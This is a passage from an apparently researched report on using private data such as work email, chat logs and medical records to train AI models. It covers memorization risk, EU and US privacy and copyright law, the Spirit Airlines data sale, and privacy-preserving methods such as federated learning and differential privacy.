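### From choosing a source to choosing a mixture

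In 2023, the developers of the Falcon models found that filtered web text can beat curated collections. The larger estimate of usable text relied on this finding. The Common Pile results suggest the finding is too general, because the better source depends on what a test measures. Developers now spend more effort on choosing how much of each source to include, as in the Marin project's 1,000 small experiments on 200 groups of documents, described earlier.

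In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues from the same year, training on the same text up to about four times taught a model almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text. The gains from further repetition shrank toward zero.

Later developers have mostly refined this finding by repeating some texts more than others. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their smaller and better sources about six times in a training run of 1T tokens. For a second model, they doubled the run to 2T tokens, which repeated some sources up to 16 times. That model still matched others with the same training budget, though the researchers expected a mixture with less repetition to do better.

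A developer can train a model on the same text more than once, which lowers the price it should pay for non-public text. Instead of buying text, it could train on useful web text it has not yet used, or train on its best text again at no cost beyond computing power. Buying a novel or an email archive makes sense only if the text teaches the model more than these alternatives do.

### Email and chat as reading material

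Chat messages and emails seem poorly suited to pretraining, mainly because they are short. At 7.5 tokens each, about 16,000 WhatsApp messages contain as many tokens as an average book. A Teams conversation of 30 messages has about 375 tokens, which gives a model very little practice connecting ideas across a long text.

Messages are also repetitive. By the earlier estimate, cleaning would remove about two thirds of the tokens in Spirit Airlines' email and chat. Even the human-written part contains many greetings, thanks and signatures, which a model quickly learns to predict.

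Missing context is harder to fix. Someone who writes "same as last time, but use the other one" may be clear to a colleague who was in the room, but during pretraining the model has to predict those words without knowing about the meeting, the file or the last time. It can learn which replies are plausible, but training can't reveal a decision that people made on the phone. Text that is hard to predict often teaches a model something, and Nishida and colleagues found that the hardest fifth of texts contributed most in the middle of training. But a chat can be hard to predict simply because much of its context is elsewhere.

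A developer can solve some of these problems by joining the messages of a thread, attaching the documents they mention and removing quoted text. The resulting text may show how people ask for help, disagree and change plans, which formal writing often leaves out. Kandpal and colleagues included question-and-answer sites, discussions of code and 20 years of chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system in their dataset, partly so that a model would learn how conversations work. The Pile includes emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

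For years, models have been able to learn the style of chat and email from public samples. Trillions more tokens in the same style would probably add little unless they covered facts and situations that public writing doesn't.

### From a work record to a training task

Work records may be more useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes successful behavior more likely. This requires a simulated environment where the model can act and a way to score the result. Linked work records can supply much of both. The ticket describes the problem, the discussion contains clues, and the fix shows what counted as a solution.

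As far as the trade coverage shows, no company has published a full account of this process, but an invented record made of the kinds of files Spirit sold can illustrate the steps. A crew scheduler opens a ticket because a report shows some night flights on the wrong day. In a Teams thread, two programmers work out that the program uses local time in one place and universal time in another. One of them changes the code. A reviewer asks for a test covering flights that land after midnight, the programmer adds it, and the scheduler closes the ticket.

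A developer could turn this into a task as follows:

1. **Link the records.** Software matches the ticket number, the thread, the code change and the test results.
2. **Remove personal details.** Consistent codes replace names, as in the Spirit sale.
3. **Go back in time.** The environment restores the code as it was just before the fix, with the emails and documents that existed then.
4. **Hide the answer.** The model sees the ticket and perhaps the early messages, but not the fix or anything written after it.
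5. **Build the scoring.** The new test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it can check the model's solution. The reviewer's comment can become another requirement.
6. **Check the task.** Engineers confirm that the original fix passes, that doing nothing fails, and that a correct solution written differently also passes.
7. **Train.** The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the choices that led to a good score.

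The ticket, thread and code change might total 1,500 tokens: 125 for a 100-word ticket, 375 for 30 short messages and 1,000 for 100 lines of code. In pretraining, a model would train on them a few times. In reinforcement learning, 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each would generate 2 million tokens from the same record. Those tokens would be synthetic, but a real outcome would determine whether each attempt succeeded.

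Usable tasks make up only a small part of an archive. Spirit's lot has 43,170 proposed code changes. If one in ten has a clear ticket and a working test, the archive would yield about 4,300 coding tasks from roughly 25 billion tokens, or one per 6 million tokens. The other emails and files could serve as background in the mock workplace, where the model has to find the relevant message among thousands of others.

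beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which excerpts a Forbes article, describes an environment of this general kind. The company micro1 sells AI developers a mock holding company in which agents practice financial services and manage complicated calendars. Its chief executive, Ali Ansari, says developers need the "noise" of real workplaces to test their models accurately. He has a product to sell, but invented tasks do tend to be tidier than real ones.

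Tasks without computer code are harder to score. An email thread may show that a manager approved a refund, but not whether that was the right decision. Someone has to write a scoring guide, which is expensive and can reward the wrong thing. The environment also needs colleagues who reply, and a model usually has to play their part. Developers can pay experts to write tasks instead of using old records, so the records have to be better or cheaper.

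Buyers seem to care more about variety than volume. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, said that one company's Slack messages can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined if the first company's conversations are varied and deep. This fits the earlier point about repeated data, since the thousandth password reset teaches a model almost nothing. Code can also be worth more than conversation. One founder received about $25,000 for a failed startup's code and expected about $15,000 for its files and messages.

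According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review also found in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing real work data with alternatives. The sales show that developers expect these records to be useful, but not how useful. A developer may buy a cheap archive just to find out.

The scaling formula implies that each extra token is worth less as training sets grow. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* argues that the next dataset of work records becomes more valuable as models improve, because a small gain may separate a system that does 99% of a job from one that does all of it. Both claims can be true because the formula describes average prediction error over all text, while a company automating its accounts needs the model to handle the few cases it still gets wrong.

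The essay treats the lack of data on private processes as the main obstacle to automating most work. That is a forecast, and better learning methods could weaken it. As one reader suggested in reply, a model that learned a company's procedures from a few examples on the job would not need thousands of other companies' archives.

### What models remember

Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. With a public web page this is mainly a copyright problem, but with a private record it can reveal something that only a few people knew. The risk is highest for text that appears many times in the training data, though models can reproduce rare text too. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including names, phone numbers and chat logs. They also recovered a random string of 87 characters that had appeared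 only ten times, all in one document.

An email archive can produce that many repetitions. If five people reply to a message and each reply quotes it, the archive holds six copies, and a model trained on four passes through the data would process the message 24 times. Ordinary deduplication may not catch this. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates only if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences, so a long reply that quotes a short message would not count as a duplicate. They also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but this leaves names and stories in place.

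Recent measurements mostly concern books. *RECAP* (2025) used an automated, multi-step method to make models reproduce passages from them. Larger models reproduced far more than smaller ones, which tended to reproduce only fragments. The method recovered much of the text of the public-domain books known to be in the training data but nothing substantial from books published after training ended, so the models had probably memorized the passages rather than guessed them.

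The *Kadrey* evidence shows much less copying than *RECAP*. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out memorized text and got no more than 50 tokens at a time from the authors' books. The authors' expert got a 50-token passage in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to copying. Meta had trained its models not to repeat certain text, which probably explains part of the difference. An internal message from before the case ended described Llama as "annoyingly good at quoting books".

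Fifty tokens are about 0.04% of an average book, and Chhabria found that Llama could not serve as a substitute for reading one. But fifty tokens would cover four Teams messages or most of a typical email, enough to connect a name with a diagnosis or a dismissal. A rate of copying too low to matter much to a novelist could therefore still harm an employee.

Famous books are also an imperfect guide to private records, because people quote them all over the web, so the same lines appear many times in a model's training data. An employee's email usually appears in only one archive, which lowers the risk, but the training data has no other version of the facts for the model to blend it with. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence a model, reduces the risk but lowers the model's quality somewhat.

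Using records for reinforcement learning probably causes less copying, because training rewards the model for solving the task rather than for predicting the words of the original messages. But a model that reads the same case in 100 attempts may still repeat a detail from it in its answers, and training reinforces those answers if they score well.

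## Who controls the data, and what does the law allow?

If a model repeats a private message, the people mentioned in the message bear most of the harm, but they seldom decide whether a developer may train on it. Whoever stores the message or holds legal rights in it usually decides, and these are often different parties.

### Who controls an email

Suppose Anna uses Gmail to write to her brother Ben, who has a Yahoo address, about their sister's cancer treatment. Google and Yahoo each store a copy and can read it. The law treats an email like a letter, so Ben may keep his copy, but Anna owns the copyright and with it the right to publish the email. Their sister has neither a copy nor the copyright, although the email is about her.

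In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids an email service from giving the contents of messages to outsiders unless the sender or a recipient consents. Ben could therefore authorize a transfer on his own, and the sister has no say. In the EU she has rights because the message concerns her health. She can assert them against a company that wants to train on the email, but not against Anna and Ben, because EU data protection law exempts purely personal correspondence.

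When a manager emails the personnel department about a mechanic's injury, the employer normally owns the copyright, a host such as Microsoft stores the text under contract, and the mechanic may never learn that the email exists. In the Spirit sale, the airline could sell such messages, and the staff had to go to court to get any influence over them.

| Holder | Who can reach the data | Who has rights in it | Who is in it |
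|---|---|---|---|
| Email, chat and social platforms | The platform, unless end-to-end encryption prevents it | Users own what they write; the platform has a license under its terms | Users and anyone they mention |
| Employers | The employer, its hosts and its software suppliers | Mainly the employer; also suppliers and customers whose secrets it keeps | Staff, applicants and customers |
| Publishers and libraries | Publishers have files, libraries have paper and scans, and Google has scans | Authors and publishers, until copyright ends | Mostly public figures and the dead |
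| Hospitals | The hospital and often the supplier of its records software | The hospital controls the records; patients can usually see their own | Patients, relatives and clinicians |
| Governments | The agency or archive | The public for US federal documents; elsewhere often the state | Taxpayers, litigants and benefit claimants |

Using data can require permission from more than one party. A library can own a letter without owning its copyright, and a hospital can own its computers without being free to sell the data on them.

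### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. A company that collects data for one purpose may not later use it for an incompatible one, the same principle that family doctors raised against the Foresight project in England. The company also needs one of six legal grounds to use the data. One is consent, but it has to be specific and people can withdraw it, which makes it nearly useless for an archive that mentions millions of people. AI developers therefore usually rely on another ground, "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object.

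In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead EU privacy regulator, that it planned to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. The commission then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion. In December 2024 the board answered that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer's aim is lawful, the personal data is necessary for that aim, and people's rights do not outweigh it.

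Meta resumed the plan the following spring. The new version covered past and future posts, photos and comments, according to the Maltese regulator's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (IDPC, 2025). It left out private messages. Users had until May 26, 2025 to object before training began, and Meta would use the public posts of anyone who didn't object, according to heise's *Meta is allowed to use your public data*.

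The Irish commission did not formally approve Meta's plan. ICLE, a law and economics research center, interpreted the commission's statement in *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data* as implying that it had no objection to legitimate interest as the legal basis. The commission noted improvements but told Meta to report back in October (Kroet, 2025). A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training, and the Hamburg regulator began an urgent procedure but dropped it.

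About 260 million of Facebook's roughly 3 billion monthly users are in the EU. If they write as much as other users, they wrote about 9T to 12T of the 100T to 140T tokens estimated for Facebook, and the public part is smaller. The right to object protects some people better than others. Someone without an account who appears in a friend's post may not know there is anything to object to, and an objection made after training does not remove what a model has already learned.

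In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR that would name legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for processing personal data for AI. The same package, the Digital Omnibus, would also narrow the definition of personal data. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A buyer of properly de-identified work records, such as email, could then argue that the GDPR did not apply to those records.

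Another proposed clause made an exception for sensitive facts, such as illness or religion, that appear by accident in training text. The GDPR mostly forbids using these without explicit consent, and a developer cannot check trillions of tokens for them by hand. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both this exception and Article 88c.

The member states opposed Article 88c in April 2026. Deleting it would leave in place the existing law, under which Meta's training went ahead, although Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* makes the deletion sound like a ban. The member states' version moves the idea to a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights by itself. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the German law firm Noerr, criticizes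 this because companies would still be uncertain of their legal position. The European Parliament must also agree to the final text.

### American law: contracts, sectors and the FTC

The United States has no general federal privacy law. A company can generally use the data it holds as its contracts and privacy policy permit, unless a sector-specific law restricts that use. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not the maker of a consumer chatbot. A discharge note that a patient pastes into a chat therefore has much less protection than the copy in the hospital's files.

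HIPAA also stops applying once records are de-identified. A hospital can do this by removing 18 listed kinds of detail, such as names and exact dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. It may then share or sell the records without asking the patients.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills some of the gaps because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training on data they already held could be illegal. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete users' pictures and the facial recognition models built from them. But the FTC's power depends largely on what a company promised, so it has less power over a company that openly reserves the right to train on user data.

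More than 20 states have copied a privacy bill first introduced in Washington State in 2019, although Washington has never passed it (Kaste, 2026, *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*). Most state privacy laws protect consumers but not employees. California's law is the main exception and has covered workers since 2023, but like the others it exempts de-identified data.

### Copyright and trade secrets

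Copyright protects the way something is written, not the facts in it, and it covers amateur writers as well as professionals. Nearly every email, message and forum post is therefore under copyright. The American fair use rulings described earlier concerned books and legal summaries, and none decided whether a company may train on private letters. Courts have traditionally been less willing to excuse the copying of unpublished work.

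Since 2019, an exception in EU copyright law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out. Most lawyers take this to include AI training. Research organizations may make such copies even if the rights holder objects. The exception does not grant access, so it is of little use to a developer who cannot get into an archive.

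Trade secret law protects facts that copyright does not, such as a price list, a chemical process or a customer's complaint history. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that sells its email may lose this protection for its own secrets. Its files also contain secrets that suppliers and customers shared under confidentiality agreements. A large bank would have to check thousands of these agreements before it could sell any of its files.

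### What chatbot makers may do with conversations

By late 2025 the terms of the three leading chatbot makers let them train on consumers' conversations unless the user changed a setting. All three promised not to train on business customers' data without permission.

| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user turns this off; never on temporary chats | No training unless the customer opts in |
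| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user leaves the setting on, and keeps them for up to five years; otherwise keeps them for 30 days | No training under its commercial terms unless the customer opts in |
| Google | Uses chats unless the user turns off activity storage; keeps those that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | No training on Workspace or paid developer traffic without permission; may use free developer traffic |

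In the United States, Meta offered no general switch to stop it from training on conversations with its assistant, while Europeans could object.

Businesses get better terms because they negotiate, pay more and have secrets to protect. Consumers have to rely on the default setting, which the company can change. Until 2025, for example, Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats. It then asked existing users whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it, and applied their choice to new and resumed conversations.

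The terms that apply to text entered into a chatbot depend on the type of account, regardless of who owns the text. An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a personal account puts the employer's document under consumer terms that the employer never accepted. Samsung restricted the use of chatbots in 2023 after engineers entered its source code into ChatGPT.

Courts can also override the terms. In the New York copyright litigation, a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to give the newspapers and authors suing it 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, including those of users who had nothing to do with the case.

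### Workers' records and the Washington bill

Employment law gives American employers broad control of what staff write on company systems. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that when workers took their jobs, they never expected this material to be used to train AI. They point out that messages may reveal union organizing, a disability, religion or family troubles. Both are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the flight attendants' union.

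Their strongest legal point is that the workers may be unable to enforce Google's promise to Spirit not to re-identify anyone. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the workers were not parties. Spirit would have little reason to sue after the sale. The union's say in choosing the assessor helps before the data is delivered, but it does not guarantee a remedy for someone whom a later holder identifies.

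EPIC also warned in its court brief that if worker data becomes a saleable asset, employers will collect as much as possible and "store it indefinitely" (EPIC, *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*). At current prices, this effect looks small. Spirit's sale, which covered eight years of email, brought in about $590 for each of the 17,000 employees who lost their jobs, so few healthy companies would increase monitoring for the money alone. The incentive to keep old records is stronger, since storage is cheap.

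Sellers reply that a failed company owes its creditors, who may include staff with unpaid wages, whatever its assets can bring. SimpleClosure, a startup that helps companies shut down, sells their code, Slack archives and email through a service called Asset Hub. It tells founders that their work still has value and "we built a platform to prove it" (quoted in CCW Digital's *LLMs are Hungry– For Failed Companies’ Slack Chats*). Its chief executive, Dori Yona, called AI companies' interest "insane", and the company says it removes all personally identifiable information (beSpacific). But EPIC's Mayu Tobin-Miyaji told WIRED that it is "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues" (EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*).

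Washington State's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would stop these sales even if the seller de-identified the records. It would also effectively keep employers from using workplace communications to train their own models, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). State Representative Mary Fosse, who is sponsoring the bill, says employers can now treat messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". The legislature next meets in January 2027.

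The bill is stricter than the Spirit terms the flight attendants accepted, which allow the sale. Their union still called those terms a "historic win" in a statement published by Aero Crew News (*AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants*, 2026). Lawyers had thought the union's objection raised a new kind of legal question and gave unions a chance to shape privacy standards early (Law360, *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*). But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and the Washington State Labor Council wants a law that covers the rest.

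At Spirit's rate of about 1.5 million tokens per employee, Washington's roughly 3.6 million workers would account for about 5T tokens of work records before cleaning. A ban in Washington would therefore remove a small part of the world's supply. It could still have a wide effect, because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in the state and large employers often apply one policy everywhere. It is less clear whether a ban could stop a sale in a federal bankruptcy court.

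Earlier bills have focused on how employers gather the data. A Washington bill restricting electronic monitoring failed to pass the state House in 2025 and returned in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington Advances Bills Regulating Employer Use of AI and Electronic Monitoring*. In Congress, the *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Chris Deluzio, would prohibit some collection of worker data and require employers to disclose the rest. Limits on collection would also protect workers from their current employer, which could keep its records under a ban on sales.

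### Government programs to widen access

The European Commission published its Data Union Strategy alongside the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The strategy would set up "data labs" to help companies and researchers find and prepare data for AI. It would also expand the Common European Data Spaces, which are shared systems for exchanging data within fields such as health, energy and farming. The strategy has no legal force of its own. Its most important legal support is the Data Act, which since September 2025 has let users of connected machines pass the machines' readings to another company, but not to the largest platforms.

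Digital rights groups called the accompanying changes to the GDPR a historic rollback of people's rights, while industry lawyers think the member states have removed most of what would have helped. The data spaces also depend on companies volunteering data that their competitors could use.

The UK's Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto. The ODI, a British nonprofit that promotes better access to data, says the aim was to bring existing research data programs together and support the AI industry. The government set aside over £100 million for the library in 2025, and has mostly been choosing datasets and designing the service. Privacy campaigners worry most about health records. The Foresight dispute shows that consent for using these records is a practical problem as well as an ethical one.

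**China's data market.** In 2020 the Chinese government listed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labor, capital and technology. A December 2022 policy divides control of data into the right to hold it, the right to process and use it, and the right to sell products made from it, so a company could sell the use of its data without settling who owns it outright. The National Data Administration has run the policy since 2023, and since 2024 companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts. This is the most developed of the four programs. Local governments have opened dozens of data exchanges, but most trading still happens outside them. The legal division of rights does not make it easier for buyers to judge data before they see it, or remove sellers' fear that customers will copy it.

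In a **data trust**, an independent body manages data for the people who contributed it and bargains on their behalf. *Reclaiming the digital commons* (Chan and Bradley, 2023) proposed a national data trust for Britain. It would collect text from the internet, the BBC, the British Library and large technology companies, charge commercial AI developers royalties, and pay the public a "Digital Commons Dividend". Other uses, such as search engines, would remain free.

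Nobody has built such a trust. Chan and Bradley admit that verifying that a developer used only the trust's data is still an open problem. A British trust would also have little power over a developer that trained on the same web pages in another country. It would have more bargaining power with material that exists in only one place, such as unpublished BBC recordings.

### Does private data favor the companies that hold it?

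The ODI argues that large companies gain as websites close their pages to crawlers, because they already have stockpiles of data, can afford lawsuits and can sign licensing deals. It reported in 2024 that nearly 14% of the most popular websites blocked Common Crawl. The FTC has also expressed concern that control over data may keep new competitors out.

Google is the best test case because no company holds more kinds of human data. Its 40 million scanned books contain 5T to 7T tokens, and the speech on YouTube contains about 7.5T. Together they are less than half the size of a 30T training set. Gmail contains about 400T, more than 13 times the size of that set, so Google's advantage in volume depends mainly on whether it may use email. Google says it does not train its Gemini models on the contents of Gmail, and its contracts with business customers forbid it from doing so. Google paid $10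 million for an airline's old messages while storing far more messages of the same kind on its own servers, which suggests that these limits do constrain it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also evidence against the argument. Neither started with a search engine, an email service or a social network, yet both have built models that compete with Google's and Meta's. They bought, licensed or copied the data they lacked. Mercor, a startup, could bid for the Spirit records, so purchases of that size are open to many companies.

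Universities and most startups could not afford the estimated $4 billion to scan the remaining books, or the $12 billion that 15T tokens of work records would cost at Spirit's price. Exclusive contracts like Google's with Spirit limit access further. The market therefore favors wealthy companies more than those with old archives.

The holder's advantage is strongest where it controls a whole field. Epic's competitors cannot buy another collection like Cosmos. Chatbot makers have a similar advantage with their own logs, which users add to every day and no one else can buy. The ODI's remedies include opening public sector data and exploring ways to open private data. These would help smaller developers most in medicine and similar fields, where a single collection is hard to replace.

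### Oversight without seeing the data

Outsiders can search Common Crawl for a dangerous document, a leaked exam or their own address, but they cannot search an airline's email or a company's chat logs. This makes it harder for an evaluator to tell whether a model solved a test or had already seen it, and for a patient to find out whether a model learned from their notes. Much of what the public knows about developers' book collections comes from documents in the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lawsuits.

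Disclosure laws reveal the least about private data. The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Under the official template, developers list the main web domains they scraped, but can describe private datasets in general terms if those datasets are not publicly known. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires only a high-level summary. Developers say this secrecy protects trade secrets, and they can also argue that publishing purchased records would expose the people in them.

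AI regulation has mostly relied on computing power, which is easier to measure than data. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds miss small models trained on the right data, and that regulators should also consider the size and content of datasets.

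On a standard test of marking out objects in pictures, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while a general model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. Image classifiers also became more accurate in less than a year while needing 42% less computation to run. The comparison of the two models is limited evidence of danger, because the smaller one was built for that kind of task, and outperforming a general model at it does not necessarily make a model dangerous.

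The models in medicine and biology make a better case. At 6 operations per parameter per token, their training totals are:

Comet, trained on hospital records: 6 × 1 billion × 1.7 trillion ≈ 10²² operations

Evo 2, trained on genomes: 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Comet's training used a thousandth of the computing power set by the EU threshold, although its training data describes the medical histories of 118 million people. Evo 2 is also below the threshold. Its developers left certain viruses out of the training data, which no rule on computing power would have required. The safeguard is incomplete, because anyone can download the model and train it further on the missing viruses.

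Rules about data would be harder to enforce than rules about computing power, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, while someone can copy a dangerous dataset onto a small disk. Gupta and colleagues also count what a model receives after training as data, such as documents it looks up to answer a question, so a single inspection before release would not be enough. Dataset size is no better a guide to danger than computing power, since the viral sequences missing from Evo 2's training data are tiny next to the data it was trained on. A regulator would have to examine the content, and for private records it would need access that the law currently gives to almost no one outside the company that holds them.

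## Can data be used for training without being handed over?

Several methods let a developer train on data without receiving a copy of it. Some have produced language models about as good as ordinary ones, although mostly from public text. The method with the strongest privacy guarantee reduces model quality the most. None of the methods determines whether the people in the records agreed to this use or how much each owner should be paid.

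### Why owners refuse to share

A seller cannot recall a dataset once the buyer has a copy, and the buyer can use it for purposes the seller never considered. Trask and Strahm, who made the "million times more data" claim, think this explains why most data never reaches a market. Each copy adds to the supply and lowers the price, and each buyer may start selling the same data in competition. One dataset can also serve thousands of purposes, and no single price can reflect its value for all of them.

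An exclusive sale of data, like Spirit Airlines' sale to Google, protects the price but brings in only one payment. A hospital or bank that is still operating also risks its reputation if the buyer's copy leaks. Owners therefore have reason to prefer methods that leave the data where it is or limit what a model can reveal about it.

### Federated learning

In ordinary training, the developer collects all the text in one place. In federated learning, a coordinator sends the model to the data owners instead. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024), in *Photon*, describe how each round works:

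1. The coordinator chooses some of the owners and sends them the current model.
2. Each owner trains the model on its own data for a while, using its own computers.
3. Each owner sends back the changed parameters, sometimes after adding noise to hide details.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts the next round.

Federated training keeps the text with its owner. It needs 64 to 512 times less communication than ordinary training, in which chips exchange updates after every step. Sani and colleagues used it to train models of up to 7 billion parameters, which predicted text better than centrally trained ones.

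In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google researchers Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with a related method and found that each matched an ordinary model of the same size. This is good evidence about quality, but one company controlled all the chips and data.

The largest such model as of March 2026 is the 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). It was trained on 1.1T tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with at least eight powerful chips could join. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2T tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the model is far behind the best current ones.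 The project is weak evidence about private records because participants trained on public web text that the organizers gave them.

Private data is harder to use because its owners hold different data and have unequal computing power. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), one of the few tests on clinical text, divided medical records at random among simulated hospitals and adapted a model of about a billion parameters to find medical terms and the relations between them. With up to five hospitals, the results nearly matched training on the pooled text. With ten, scores fell by 3.9% for terms and 7.5% for relations. Real hospitals write notes differently, so scores would probably fall further with them than with this random split.

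*Project Tapestry*, a September 2026 report by the nonprofit coalition AI Alliance, describes a trial in which organizations in India, Australia and the United States exchanged only model parameters. When they merged their models half as often, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site, which had faster computers than the Australian one, finished first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates.

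Larger federated language models for private data are still mostly plans. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of a 27B EURO STACK LLM Using SYNNQ Pulse* outlines a European model of 27 billion parameters. Flower (2026), which makes the software that Photon uses, built Endeavor 1.0 on other developers' freely downloadable models.

Five drug companies are training OpenFold3, a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins, on their secret data, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The companies share an interest in the result, and their data comes in similar forms, which is seldom true of email archives.

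### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and hidden from whoever runs the machine. The data owner first gets a signed report from the chip showing which program it has loaded. If the program is the agreed one, the owner sends the encrypted data and the key. The chip decrypts the data inside the enclave, trains the model and releases only the result. A hospital could train a model this way on a cloud company's computers without letting the company read its records.

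Enclaves should not reduce a model's quality, because the chips do the same arithmetic as usual, but they do slow the work down. Tests on Nvidia's H100 chips have found slowdowns of under 10% when running a language model on one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and encrypting that traffic takes extra work. Trask and Strahm recommend the method but don't name any language model that a developer has trained this way, or report a measured slowdown.

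The owner also has to trust the chip's maker. In 2025 university researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory. Someone with physical access to the machine, such as a dishonest cloud operator, could try the same attack.

### Differential privacy

Federated learning and enclaves don't stop the finished model from memorizing passages. Differential privacy reduces that risk with a mathematical guarantee that training gives nearly the same results whether or not any one record is in the data. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities:

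P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

This must hold for every possible set of results, and also when the two probabilities are swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how far they may differ, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values give more privacy.

Suppose a hospital trains a model with differential privacy, using ε = 2 and a negligible δ. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that had a 1% chance without a certain patient's record has at most a 7.4% chance with it. An outsider who was initially 50% sure that the record was in the data could become at most 88% sure by studying the model. With ε = 0.1, these limits would be 1.1% and 52.5%. At ε = 0, no record would have any effect, so the model would learn nothing from the data.

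The training program works out how each short piece of text would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed size down to that size. It then sums the changes from many pieces and adds random noise. The noise matters less when each step uses more pieces.

Google's VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model pretrained entirely this way when it came out in 2025, and no larger one seems to have followed. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained it with ε of at most 2. It has only a billion parameters, but training took a great deal of computing power:

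100,000 steps × 517,989 pieces × 1,024 tokens ≈ 53T tokens

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on about 52 trillion tokens takes about four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset. That is over 2,600 times the usual scaling-law guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the training takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3, which has 175 times as many parameters.

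| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, ordinary training | GPT-2, 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate the loss at roughly five years of progress. The drop is largest on TriviaQA, probably because the training program treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in longer answers. On AI topics, an average of 43.2% of the statements in VaultGemma's answers were accurate, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3.

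A memorization test confirmed the privacy gain. Sinha and colleagues gave the models 50-token openings from about a million training texts and checked whether each model continued with the original words. They found no memorized text in VaultGemma and some in every ordinary Gemma model.

But the guarantee covers one 1,024-token sequence rather than one person, and it counts copies separately. If an email appears in six sequences because people quoted it in replies, the worst-case ε for that email is 12. Since e¹² is about 160,000, the formal guarantee is then almost worthless, even if the model doesn't repeat the email. Anyone using this method on work records would have to group each person's messages first, which would require more noise.

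A less demanding option is to train on public text without noise and add noise only when adapting the model to private records. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the public text may also contain personal details. But a hospital's main concern is its own records, which the noise would protect.

### Modules that an owner can withdraw

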